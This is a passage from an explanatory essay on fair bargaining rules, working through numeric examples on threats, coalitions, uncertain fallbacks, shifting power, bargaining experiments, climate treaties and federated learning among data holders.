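B can be in a weak position even if no one has threatened it. Sen's main objection to treating bargaining solutions as fair was that, when unemployment is high, workers may agree to terrible wages and conditions because they would starve without a job. Sen accepted that a theory of bargaining might predict this result, but he denied that this made the result good.

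Suppose a drought reduces B's fallback from 10 to 0 and leaves everything else the same. The equal-gains division then moves from (75, 25) to (80, 20), so B receives a smaller share because it needs the agreement more. The constrained rule stays at (60, 40). Sen's objection therefore counts against equal gains and any other rule that lowers a party's share when its fallback gets worse.

One could reply that B still signs voluntarily. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, examines the principle that governments shouldn't stop adults from making voluntary contracts that harm nobody else. Economists widely accept this principle, but Basu points out that it is ill-defined unless we know what "voluntary" means. Nobody forces the workers in Sen's example to sign, but their only alternative is starvation. Mutual benefit doesn't always make a contract legal, either. The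 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selling oneself into slavery is illegal, even though it could benefit both the master and the slave, who could pay off debts.

### Correcting the starting point

Gauthier wants to remove ill-gotten advantages before bargaining begins. In *Morals by Agreement*, he adapts a condition from John Locke, usually called the *proviso*, which forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. To check whether A has done this, we ask what B would have had if A hadn't been there. If A took 20 units from B, who would otherwise have had 30, the two must bargain from (40, 30). A also can't improve its terms by threatening to destroy B's property. Gauthier applies his rule of equal relative concessions only after this correction.

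The proviso does not help a party that is weak through bad luck, since B would have suffered from the drought even if A had not existed. It does not help Rawls's violinist either, because Gauthier allows people to make others worse off to avoid becoming worse off themselves, and the drummer would lose by playing less for the violinist's sake.

Rawls's baseline of equal division is a more thorough correction, since thefts, threats and droughts don't affect it, but A would still refuse an equal division. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls contrasting this baseline with what people have or can expect in a society where property is already very unequal.

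A party that profits from the uncorrected baseline may not accept a corrected one. Gauthier describes masters who offer to free their slaves in exchange for continued service. The masters would save what they spend on coercion and the slaves would escape the whip, so both sides seem to gain. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to go on serving. The story gives A a reason to accept fair terms if it needs B's willing cooperation and can no longer force B to cooperate, but not if A can refuse, keep the 20 units it took, and live on its 60.

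Whether A signs depends on how much A loses from the correction. If A took x units from B, undoing the theft lowers A's fallback by x and raises B's by x, so equal gains gives A 75 − x instead of 75. A will still accept this if x is at most 15. If x is 20, the corrected division is (55, 45), and A refuses.

The constrained rule allows no correction, because it already gives A only its actual fallback of 60, and A will refuse anything less. Equal gains is easier to combine with a modest correction because A has a gain to give up. When the theft is larger, the best division B can get is (60, 40), whichever rule it started from. A supporter of the proviso can advise B to accept this while denying that A is owed 60, much as Cohen would have the parents pay the kidnapper.

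### Bargaining that resists threats

The most direct defence against a threat is to bargain as though nobody had made it. Under equal gains, B would keep insisting on 25 units and refuse 22.5. If A knows that B will hold out, A gains nothing from the threat and would lose 5 units by carrying it out, so it has no reason to commit itself. But if A has already committed itself, B loses everything it has by holding out for another 2.5 units. B must also be able to distinguish threats from things A would do anyway. Rawls's drummer disturbs the violinist but makes no threat in Sen's sense, because he would play in any case.

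In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013), Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai propose another solution, the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive value". It splits a two-party game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each party gets half of the largest total they can produce together. In the competitive part, each party tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, and the party that is behind when both play as well as they can pays the other half the difference. In the running example, the cooperative part gives each party 50. If only A can make a threat, A leads by 55, so B pays A 27.5 and they end at (77.5, 22.5). If both can make threats, A leads by 45 and they end at (72.5, 27.5).

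Nash's model gave the same divisions. Kalai and Kalai argue that the main theories of bargaining with threats agree whenever two parties can make side payments. The coco value therefore still rewards parties for the threats they could make, but it calculates what those threats are worth so that the parties can settle without carrying them out. Kalai and Kalai derive it partly from the condition that having fewer actions available never helps a party. A new way of harming the other party is an extra action, so by this condition acquiring one never leaves a party worse off.

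The coco value also requires binding agreements and is hard to extend to larger groups. Rachmilevitch has shown that with more than two parties, the conditions behind it are inconsistent with a mild requirement about parties who make no difference to the game.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer try to make threats less harmful. In their model, each party bargains through a representative, such as a lawyer or computer program, and can instruct it to value outcomes differently than the party does. New instructions are a *safe Pareto improvement* if they leave every party at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives play.

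Suppose B tells its representative to treat the loss of a worthless token as a loss of 10 units, A tells its representative to threaten the token instead of B's property, and the representatives otherwise bargain as before. If the talks fail, A spends 5 units destroying the token and is no worse off than if it had carried out the original threat, while B is better off because it keeps its 10 units. If the talks succeed, B's representative gives in to the new threat just as it would have given in to the old one, and the result is again (77.5, 22.5).

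A safe Pareto improvement of this kind therefore limits the damage when bargaining fails, but not what A can extract when bargaining succeeds. Each party also has to trust that the other has changed its representative's instructions, and B needs assurance that A won't threaten the token and the property together. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, under some assumptions about how the representatives play, finding such improvements is computationally hard. B has another reason to hesitate if A was holding back partly to avoid ruining B. A may make the threat more readily once only a token is at stake, and B will then have to pay more often.

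## Coalitions, uncertain fallbacks and shifts of power

Most of the comparisons so far have involved two parties who know each other's fallbacks and divide one total once. When these conditions don't hold, equal gains seems to have a practical advantage. At (75, 25), A is 15 units above its fallback, so a small mistake about A's prospects won't make it refuse, whereas at (60, 40) it might. How much this margin helps depends on what could make A leave and which other parties could leave with it.

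### Two parties who can leave together

Suppose three parties would each get 0 alone. Parties 1 and 2 could produce 90 together, any other pair would produce 0, and all three together could produce 100. Since the fallbacks are the same, equal gains, equal levels and the constrained rule all give each party 33⅓. Every party is then far above its fallback, but parties 1 and 2 get only 66⅔ between them, so they would do better to leave, produce 90 and take 45 each.

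An equal split is therefore outside the core, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving. A division in the core must give parties 1 and 2 at least 90 between them, so party 3 can get at most 10. The most equal division that meets this condition is (45, 45, 10), which is also Dutta and Ray's solution.

Guarantees to individuals cannot capture this condition. Promising 45 each to 1 and 2 would keep them from leaving, but it would also rule out the division (50, 40, 10), even though 1 and 2 have no joint reason to leave under it. Nozick's better endowed are such a group, since they could cooperate among themselves.

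A supporter of equal gains might treat the pair as a single party with a fallback of 90. The surplus is then 10, the pair gets 95, and the division is (47.5, 47.5, 5), which is in the core. But this works only because just one group might leave. Suppose instead that 1 and 2 could produce 80, 1 and 3 could produce 60, and 2 and 3 could produce 40. If pairs split their output equally, the parties could get at most 40, 40 and 30 in a pair. These amounts add up to 110, more than the total of 100, because party 1 can't leave with both of the others at once. Subtracting them from the total leaves no surplus to divide, although many divisions would keep everyone in. Someone who treats what groups can get as a limit on the division can still choose (40, 40, 20), the most equal division in the core.

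Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, reach a similar view by extending Nash's rule to groups. They still subtract each individual's fallback, but they choose only among divisions that no group would leave. In the first example this gives (45, 45, 10). The rule in Compte and Jehiel's *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (2010), which selects the core division with the largest product of payoffs, gives the same result. If 1 and 2 could produce only 60 together, each party would get 33⅓, and the division would be the same if they could produce only 50. An individual's fallback, by contrast, affects the result even when that party's payoff is well above it.

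Vohra and Ray derive this difference from Nash's conditions and a new one. The new condition applies when a rule chooses X over Y and no group would leave either. It requires that there be some way to scale up every party's payoff under both X and Y that doesn't improve what groups could get by leaving and doesn't change the rule's choice. They think this requirement is weak but leave the reader to judge it. They also doubt that subtracting fallbacks before dividing is a moral imperative, and suggest a "pragmatic ethic" of making overall payoffs as equal as possible unless some group would walk away.

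This gives equal levels less support than it might seem to. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, an earlier version of the paper, Ray and Vohra (2024) subtract only what a party has while no group has formed, not what it could get by leaving alone. So for individuals the theory allows either (75, 25) or (60, 40). As in the bargaining models, the result depends on whether A has its 60 during the talks or must walk away to get it. A defender of equal gains who accepts that a group's power to leave is only a limit still has to explain why A's own power to leave should count for more.

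Sometimes no rule can hold everyone together. If three parties have 100 units to divide and any pair could produce 90 alone, every pair would need at least 90 to stay. Adding the three pairs counts each party twice, so the parties would need 135 units in total. Vohra and Ray restore stability by binding departing groups to the same rule, as Dutta and Ray do, and by assuming that a group leaves only if every member strictly gains. A departing pair could then offer each member only 45, so (45, 45, 10) survives, with any of the three parties receiving the 10.

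That restriction has odd effects, however. In the original example, where parties 1 and 2 are the only productive pair, it allows (45, 27.5, 27.5), because party 1 wouldn't gain by leaving on equal terms. Party 2 would offer party 1 46 to leave with it, but the restriction forbids this. A group's prospects may also depend on what the others do next. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, two of four firms consider abandoning a cartel, and their profits depend on whether the other two stay together.

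### When B can only estimate A's fallback

Return to A and B, and suppose B isn't sure what A would get by refusing. B's estimate follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. B makes a single offer, and A accepts if the offer is at least its true fallback. Otherwise B is back at 10. If B offers x, then

B's expected level = 10 + (90 − x) × (chance that A accepts x)

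| Offer to A | Chance that A accepts | B's level if A accepts | B's expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 40 | 25.0 |
| 66 | 88% | 34 | 31.2 |
| 75 | 99.9% | 25 | 25.0 |

B does best by offering about 66, which leaves about a 12% risk that A will refuse. Offering 60 would save a few units but raise that risk too much, while offering 75 would give up more units than the extra safety is worth. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes the same choice for a state that wants territory. A larger demand brings a greater risk of war but a better outcome if the other state gives in, and under broad conditions the best demand carries some risk.

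Greater uncertainty never leads B to offer as much as 75, however large the standard deviation σ is. Take any offer x of 75 or more, and let z = (x − 60)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which x exceeds 60. If B adds a small amount e, it loses e whenever A would have accepted anyway. That happens more than half the time, so the expected loss is more than e/2. The addition also raises the chance of acceptance by eφ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Acceptance is worth 90 − x to B, so the expected gain is (90 − x) × eφ(z)/σ. Because x is at least 75, 90 − x is no larger than x − 60, which equals σz. The expected gain is therefore at most e × zφ(z), which never exceeds 0.25e. Raising the offer from 75 or above loses B more than it gains, so B's best offer is below 75.

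The best offer never goes above about 67, which it reaches when σ is about 8. At higher σ, extra units add too little safety to be worth offering, and once σ exceeds about 24 the best offer is below 60. Uncertainty therefore gives B a reason to add a safety margin to the constrained rule, and (66, 34) is still much closer to equal levels than (75, 25).

Equal gains has a stronger case if the only aim is to make agreement as likely as possible. Suppose a mediator proposes one division and is equally unsure about both fallbacks. The best proposal is then (75, 25), since it leaves both parties the same margin for error. If the standard deviation is 5 for each fallback, the probability that both parties accept is 99.7%, compared with 97.7% for (70, 30). An egalitarian may well think that five more units for B are worth the extra risk. The argument also depends on the uncertainty being equal.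 If the mediator knows B's fallback more precisely than A's, the safest proposal gives A more than 75.

B could ask A what its fallback is, but A has a reason to exaggerate. Fearon shows that in his model, if a state loses nothing by making an announcement, its opponent will make the same demand whatever the state announces. Before the war of 1904, for instance, Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its forces were, and Japan might have ruined its plan for winning by explaining it.

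An arbitrator who relies on the parties' own claims has this problem under either rule, since claiming a higher fallback then benefits a party just as having one does. The constrained rule gives the strong party a greater incentive to lie than equal gains does, but equal gains gives both parties an incentive. If their claims add up to more than 100, the arbitrator will find no gains to divide.

### When today's stronger party will be weaker tomorrow

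Uncertainty should fade as the parties get to know each other. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) cites Fearon's observation that many civil wars continue even though both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years. Powell instead examines what happens when bargaining power shifts over time and nobody can enforce promises about later divisions.

Suppose A and B have 100 units to share in each of two periods, and B's position improves between them.

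| | Fallbacks | Equal gains | Constrained equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | (60, 10) | (75, 25) | (60, 40) |
| Period 2 | (30, 40) | (45, 55) | (50, 50) |
| Both periods | | (120, 80) | (110, 90) |

In each period, equal gains puts A 15 units above its fallback. But suppose A can also refuse now and use its present strength to secure 65 units in each period, leaving B with 10. That gives A 130 units in total, so it refuses equal gains, the constrained rule and equal levels. The parties waste 50 of the 200 units even though everyone can see what will happen.

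B would like to promise A 65.5 units in each period, which would be enough for A to sign. But A has no reason to believe the promise, because keeping it in the second period would leave B with 34.5 units when it could get 40 by refusing. The solution is to give A more in the first period. If A gets 86 units then and the equal-gains share of 45 in the second period, it has 131 in total and signs. B gets 69 instead of 20, and the agreement doesn't depend on a promise that B will later want to break.

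Paying early has a limit. B can hand over at most the whole 100 in the first period, and in the second it can credibly leave A no more than 60. A will therefore refuse if it can secure more than 160 by acting now. Powell's general condition for breakdown, leaving aside any discount for delay, is

(B's guarantee from period 2 on) − (B's guarantee if A acts now) > total − (what both can guarantee if A acts now)

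If A could secure 85 in each period, the left side would be 40 − 20 = 20 and the right side 200 − (170 + 20) = 10. The shift in B's favour would exceed the surplus, so no credible deal would satisfy A, even though both would gain from reaching one. This problem affects every rule, because it depends on what B can credibly pay, not on what anyone thinks is fair.

Fearon explains preventive war by a declining state's fear of the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The state may attack even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone would have known that nothing could hold it to the promise. This made Germany more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

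Another remedy is for the rising party to limit its own growth. European states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. If B could keep the second-period fallbacks at (45, 25), equal gains would give A 60 in that period and 135 in all, enough to prevent a refusal. But a concession can also cause a shift of power. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more.

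Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, finds the same mechanism in models of coups. A government of the poor may promise low taxes to a rich elite that could overthrow it during a crisis, but the elite expects the promise to lapse when the crisis ends. He also questions how often such breakdowns occur, since the shift in power must exceed the whole surplus and a party losing power can often spend more on defending its position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligent AI and argues that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

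The two rules lead to different results when A is less tempted to leave the agreement. If A could secure only 58 in each period, or 116 in total, it would accept equal gains applied afresh each period, which gives it 120, but not the constrained rule, which gives it 110.

The comparison changes if the parties apply each rule once to the whole 200 units, taking account of what A can secure by acting now. If A can secure 130, equal gains gives (155, 45) and the constrained rule gives (130, 70), and B can be relied on to carry out either division. If A can secure 150, equal gains gives (165, 35), but B won't accept 35 in total because B can get 40 in the second period alone. The constrained rule gives (150, 50), which the parties can reach by dividing the units (90, 10) and then (60, 40). A supporter of equal gains would have to give A 160 instead of 165, because B can't be relied on to accept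 less than 40.

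## What people and states accept: bargaining experiments and climate treaties

The argument for equal gains depends partly on the claim that a party refuses any agreement that leaves it below its fallback. Some of the argument's defenders add that a party insists on gaining as much as everyone else. Economists can test both claims by giving two people a sum to divide and fixing what each will get if they don't agree. Climate treaties are a less controlled test, but the stakes are far higher and no state has to join.

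### Stronger parties who settle for half

In *The Coase Theorem* (1982), Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had pairs of people bargain face to face. One person in each pair, chosen by chance, had a much better fallback than the other. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich put the better fallback at between 79% and 85% of the total and the other at little or nothing. With fallbacks of 79 and 0 out of 100, equal gains gives (89.5, 10.5) and the constrained rule gives (79, 21). A substantial number of pairs split the money equally instead, which at these fallbacks leaves the favoured person with 29 units less than their fallback.

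People may be more generous to someone sitting opposite them. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that pairs who agreed also had to sign a record sheet together, so nobody could take a large share anonymously.

Hoffman and Spitzer returned to the question in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985). This time some people got the better position by chance and others by winning a game of skill, and some were told that it was acceptable to exploit the position. Winning the game made little difference by itself. People exploited their advantage only if they had won it and had also been told that they could, and being told mattered more. Nozick would expect people to respect an advantage that someone has earned, but these bargainers seem to have wanted permission as well.

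### How much a better fallback is worth

An equal split is easier to agree on when neither party could do better alone. Anbarci and Feltovich therefore separated cases where one person's fallback was more than half the total from cases where neither person's was. They measured how far a change in either fallback moved the final division. The rules make different predictions about this:

| Rule | Effect on A's level of one more unit in A's fallback | Effect on A's level of one more unit in B's fallback | Combined size |
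|---|---|---|---|
| Equal levels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal gains | +½ | −½ | 1 |
| Constrained equal levels, both fallbacks below half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained equal levels, A's fallback above half | +1 | 0 | 1 |

In an earlier experiment of theirs, with totals of £5 and £20, people responded to differences in fallbacks about half as strongly as equal gains predicts. If A's fallback is 40 and B's is 10 out of a total of 100, equal gains gives A 65 and equal levels gives A 50. A response half as strong would give A about 57.5, midway between the two.

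In the 2017 experiment, participants earned their fallbacks by doing a simple, repetitive task. In some pairs, the two people then each made one demand at the same time, and got only their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than the total. Other pairs could exchange offers freely until time ran out. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was more than half the total.

People responded least to the fallbacks when they made simultaneous demands and neither fallback exceeded half. With simultaneous demands, an equal split is a safe guess about what the other person will ask for. People responded more when they could exchange offers, and more again when one person would have lost money by splitting equally. The response reached roughly the predicted size only when both conditions held.

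That last case resembles A's position, with a fallback of 60 out of 100, but it doesn't support (75, 25) over the constrained rule. As the table shows, the constrained rule also predicts a combined response of 1 once A's fallback is above half. Averaged over the two parties, it also predicts the same separate effects as equal gains, because A's level rises one for one with A's fallback and B's level falls one for one with it. Telling the rules apart would require separate estimates for the stronger and the weaker party.

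Experiments can also test fallbacks that are too low to be worth taking. If A and B are dividing 100, and A could leave for 30 and B for 10, equal gains gives (60, 40), while deal-me-out ignores both exits and gives (50, 50). The 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues compared predictions of this kind. In *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991) examined the difference between leaving by choice and having the talks break down. Navarro and Veszteg say both experiments support deal-me-out in games where the parties take turns making offers.

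### Dividing 150 hens

Navarro and Veszteg's own experiment was much less structured. They recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, and had them bargain anonymously in pairs over 150 virtual hens. Each hen laid one or two eggs, which its owner sold to the experimenters for a euro cent or a yen apiece. The pairs had five minutes to agree and could send offers and messages whenever they liked. Both people could see what each would earn from any division. Participants got a new partner each round. Across 12 treatments, the experimenters varied what each person would get without an agreement, the number of eggs per hen and the taxes on high earnings.

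About 86% of pairs reached an agreement. Equal earnings were the most common result, at 45.5% of agreements, followed by the deal-me-out division at 43% and equal gains at 24%. These groups overlap because the rules sometimes give the same division. In one treatment the two positions were identical, so every rule gave an equal split, and about nine in ten pairs chose it. That treatment accounts for more than a third of the agreements that matched equal gains.

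On average, though, deal-me-out came closest to what people agreed, equal gains came second and equal earnings did worse than either. Equal earnings could be exactly right most often and still do worse on average because, when pairs with very unequal fallbacks didn't split their earnings equally, they often ended up a long way from equality.

The rules conflict most clearly in the five treatments where equal earnings would give the stronger party less than its fallback. The table lists the stronger party first and gives amounts in cents or yen.

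| Fallbacks | Equal levels | Constrained equal levels | Equal gains | Stronger party's loss under equal levels | Agreements with nobody below their fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (120, 60) | (100, 100) | (120, 90) | (140, 80) | 17% | 47% |
| (90, 30) | (75, 75) | (90, 60) | (105, 45) | 17% | 79% |
| (180, 30), no tax | (100, 100) | (180, 60) | (200, 50) | 44% | 48% |
| (180, 30), tax on the stronger party | (100, 100) | (180, 60) | (200, 50) | 44% | 63% |
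| (180, 30), tax on the weaker party | (69, 69) | (180, 50) | (197, 47) | 62% | 82% |

Across all 12 treatments, 85% of agreements left nobody below their fallback, meaning what they could have had by quitting. But in three of these five treatments, between 37% and 53% of agreements left somebody below it. Economists have usually treated the participation constraint as too obvious to need testing, but here people often broke it even though they could have left at any moment. Most of the agreements that broke it began with the weaker party proposing equal earnings and refusing to take less.

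The stronger party's willingness to accept equality depended partly on how much it would lose. Exactly equal earnings made up 32% of agreements in the two treatments where they would leave the stronger party 17% below its fallback, and about 19% in the two where they would leave it 44% below. Nobody agreed to them when the loss was 62%. In that treatment, Navarro and Veszteg found that equal gains fitted best, with deal-me-out close behind. The two rules recommend similar divisions there, (197, 47) and (180, 50), so the result is only weak evidence for equal gains over deal-me-out.

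The stronger party also tended to get a little more than it would under deal-me-out. Both parties got more than their fallbacks in 79% of all agreements, while in only 6% at least one party got exactly its fallback and neither got less. An offer to A of slightly more than 60 is therefore more typical than an offer of exactly 60.

The conflict between equality and fallbacks made agreement less likely, multiplying the odds by 0.59 after adjusting for differences in productivity, fallbacks and opening offers. If 80% of pairs would otherwise have agreed, the conflict would reduce that share to about 70%.

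Navarro and Veszteg report that in 64% of the pairs that failed, the weaker party refused to earn less than the stronger one, even when the stronger party had opened with an offer that would have left both better off. However, a footnote describes the same 64% as the pairs in which the stronger party made such an opening offer. The figure is therefore firmer evidence about what stronger parties offered than about why weaker parties refused. Still, these failures are hard to explain if only the strong need a reason to sign, since an offer of equal gains would not have persuaded a weaker party that compared earnings.

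An experiment that Anbarci and Feltovich describe suggests that such refusals also depend on what else the stronger party could have offered. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Falk and colleagues allowed proposers only two offers. People rejected a demand for 80% of the money much more often when the proposer could have asked for half than when the only alternative was to ask for everything. Whether B accepts 40 may therefore depend on whether it thinks A could have offered more.

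### From small sums to large ones

Participants in Paris earned an average of €11.25 from about 90 minutes of bargaining, plus €7 for attending. Someone who gives up 20 cents to avoid an argument might not give up 20% of a salary. The experimenters also assigned the fallbacks, so participants had less reason to feel entitled to a good one than Moulin's violinist has to feel entitled to his salary. Participants could see each other's earnings, which made equal earnings easy to aim for. When one party's hens laid twice as many eggs, pairs often gave that party 50 hens and the other 100, so that both earned the same.

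The wording of the task doesn't seem to explain the results. Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment with 84 new participants, who divided tokens instead of hens and read nothing about farms or taxes. Deal-me-out again fit the results best, and 86% of agreements gave everyone at least their fallback.

Much larger sums were at stake on *Divided*, a British television quiz in which three contestants built up a jackpot together and then had to agree unanimously on who would get each of three unequal shares. The questions were worth up to £225,000 in total. Contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares and tended to get them, so the bargaining did not depend on nerve alone, even with large stakes. This may suggest that people reward contributions, as a defender of equal gains might hope. But every contestant got nothing if the talks failed, so the programme provides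 no evidence on whether people would equalize gains when some would have more than others without a deal.

### Paying a polluter to stop

States differ from students in many ways, but they do have a real right to refuse, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Eric Posner and David Weisbach base their approach to climate policy on this fact in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). Their principle of "International Paretianism" requires that every state regard itself as better off with a climate treaty than without one. (The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off.) This is the participation constraint applied to states. Posner and Weisbach present it as a condition for getting a treaty, not as an account of justice. They think rich countries should do more for poor ones, but that a climate treaty is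 usually the wrong way to do it.

The condition is hard to meet because the states that emit most aren't always the ones that warming harms most. Nordhaus and Boyer, in *Warming the World* (2000), estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India about 4.9% of its income and Africa 3.9%, but the United States less than 0.5% and China about 0.2%. They expected Russia to gain slightly. Many later estimates of the damage are considerably higher, but poor, hot countries still do worst in most of them.

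Suppose A is a large emitter with 60 units and B is a vulnerable country with 10. If A cut its emissions, it would pay 10 units and avoid 4 units of damage to itself, while B would avoid 36. The cut adds 30 units overall, but without any payment it leaves A at 54, which is 6 below its fallback. The familiar divisions then correspond to different payments:

| Terms | Payment | Levels |
|---|---|---|
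| Equal levels | A pays B 4 | (50, 50) |
| A cuts emissions and nobody pays | None | (54, 46) |
| Constrained equal levels | B pays A 6 | (60, 40) |
| Equal gains | B pays A 21 | (75, 25) |

International Paretianism rules out the first two rows. It allows any payment from B to A between 6 and 36 units, so it doesn't favor equal gains over the constrained rule. Both rules make the victim pay the polluter, which is the usual objection to Posner and Weisbach's principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who argues against Weisbach in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), regards it as a form of extortion.

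Posner and Weisbach can answer that B is far better off at 40 than at 10, and that nobody can make A cut its emissions for nothing. That is a good reason for B to pay 6 units, but not the other 15 that equal gains requires, since A would already have stopped polluting for 6. Those 15 units have to be defended as fair, which is hard to do when A contributes to the surplus only by no longer doing damage. If B had a right not to suffer the damage, the fair starting point would be (54, 46), and A could not demand payment for cutting its emissions.

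Money for climate policy mostly flows from rich countries to poor ones. In 2009, rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first did so in 2022. At the UN talks in 2024, they accepted a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. This can be consistent with International Paretianism, because a government may think that the spending serves its country's interests or values. But the principle is difficult to test if whatever a state agrees to counts as making it better off in its own judgment, because then no treaty that states sign could violate it.

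### The advantage of staying out

A state can benefit from a climate treaty without joining it, because everyone shares the benefit of lower emissions. How well a state does by refusing therefore depends on whether the treaty collapses or the others go ahead without it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

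A simplified version of his argument has ten identical countries. For each country, cutting emissions costs 3.5 units and gives all ten countries, itself included, 1 unit each. No country will make the cut alone. If all ten do, each is 6.5 units better off than without a treaty. Because the countries are identical, equal gains also leave them at equal levels.

But a country that stays out while the other nine cut emissions gets 9 units and pays nothing. Suppose the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group, so they cut emissions only if there are at least four of them.

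| Members | What members do | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Cut emissions | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Cut emissions | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | Cut emissions | 6.5 | – |

With five members, any of them would do better to leave, since it would then get 4 units instead of 1.5. With four, nobody leaves, because the remaining three would stop cutting emissions and the country that left would get nothing. So only a treaty of four is self-enforcing. It produces 26 units of total benefit, compared with 65 for a treaty of ten.

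Dividing the gains equally doesn't solve this problem. If each country measured its gain from what it could get by staying out alone, these fallbacks would total 90 units, but the ten countries have only 65 to share. All the countries can be willing to take part when there is less to gain. If the cut cost 9.5 units instead of 3.5, it would be worth making only if all ten countries joined. All would stay, but each would be only half a unit better off. Barrett likewise found that a self-enforcing treaty could have many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

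Treaties can overcome the problem by changing what a state gets if it refuses. In the example, a trade penalty of more than 2.5 units on outsiders would keep all ten countries in. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), attributes much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to its restrictions on trade with non-members. Such a penalty works only if outsiders believe members will impose it even though restricting trade usually hurts members too.

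States have also paid others to join. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance for developing countries. The payments depended on those costs, not on an equal share of the world's gains, so they were closer to the constrained rule than to equal gains. Under a 1911 treaty to protect fur seals, Japan and Canada stopped hunting the animals at sea. In return, the United States and Russia, which controlled the main breeding islands, each gave them a share of the skins taken on land.

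### The Paris Agreement and the United States

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state decides how far to limit its emissions and must submit a new plan every five years. A committee reviews compliance, but it can't punish anyone. Almost every state joined, which isn't surprising, since a government that promises only what it already wants to do has little to lose by signing.

The Paris Agreement has wide participation but modest emissions cuts. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* for 2025 projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if states carry out their plans in full and about 2.8°C under current policies. This is a weakness of relying on consent alone, because an agreement that requires very little of anyone can easily avoid leaving any state below its fallback.

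Even these terms haven't kept the United States in. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind developed countries without setting commitments for developing ones. The first condition resembles the participation constraint. The second compares America's burden with that of other countries, so a treaty could fail it even if the United States gained from joining. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted later that year, set binding limits only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it.

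The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month his administration also announced that it would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

The United States had set its own target each time, and the agreement imposed no penalty for missing it. The terms hardly changed from one decision to the next, but the government did, so a state's estimate of what it gains from an agreement can depend on who is in office. In 2017 Trump also objected that the agreement let China keep increasing its emissions for years while the United States cut its own. The weaker bargainers in Paris and Tokyo made a similar complaint about relative burdens, but here it came from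 one of the strongest parties. A larger American gain might have helped, but a government that doubts the benefits of cutting emissions won't accept other countries' figures for how much it has gained.

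## AI models trained for groups that can leave

A hospital that builds an AI model with other hospitals can check what it gains by testing the shared model on its own patients. This is more direct than judging the gains from a climate treaty, where a government has to rely on disputed forecasts.

Hospitals and companies can train a shared model without handing over their data by using *federated learning*. A central server sends the current model to every data holder. Each holder trains it further on its own data and sends back the changes, and the server averages the changes and repeats the process. A holder's fallback is the model it could train alone. If the shared model makes more mistakes on the holder's data than the fallback would, the holder has a reason to leave.

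The designers must choose what the training optimizes. If they minimize the error of the worst-served holder, they apply the equal-levels rule. They can also measure each holder's improvement over its own model, which takes the holders' fallbacks into account.

### When one model can't suit everyone

In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) studied a simple case to work out when data holders would stay in a group that shares a model. Each holder wants to estimate an average for its own population, such as the average effect of a procedure on a hospital's patients. Sharing reduces random noise in the estimate, but it also makes the estimate reflect patients who differ from the hospital's own.

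In their main example, individual measurements have a variance of 10 and the true averages of different holders have a variance of 1. A holder with n samples then has an expected squared error of 10/n alone. If a shared estimate gives holder i the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, holder j's error is

10 × Σᵢ wᵢ²/nᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢ² + (1 − wⱼ)²

The first term comes from noise and the other two from differences between the holders. Three holders with 5 samples each reduce their errors from 2 to 1.3 by sharing. With 25 samples each, sharing would double their errors from 0.4 to 0.8. Sharing reduces their errors only when each has fewer than 10 samples, which is the ratio of the two variances.

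The rules conflict when some holders have much more data than others. Suppose two small holders have 5 samples each and a large one has 25. Donahue and Kleinberg give the first three rows of this table, and the others follow from their formulas. Lower numbers are better.

| Arrangement | Error of each small holder | Error of the large holder |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| The small holders share, the large one works alone | 1.50 | 0.40 |
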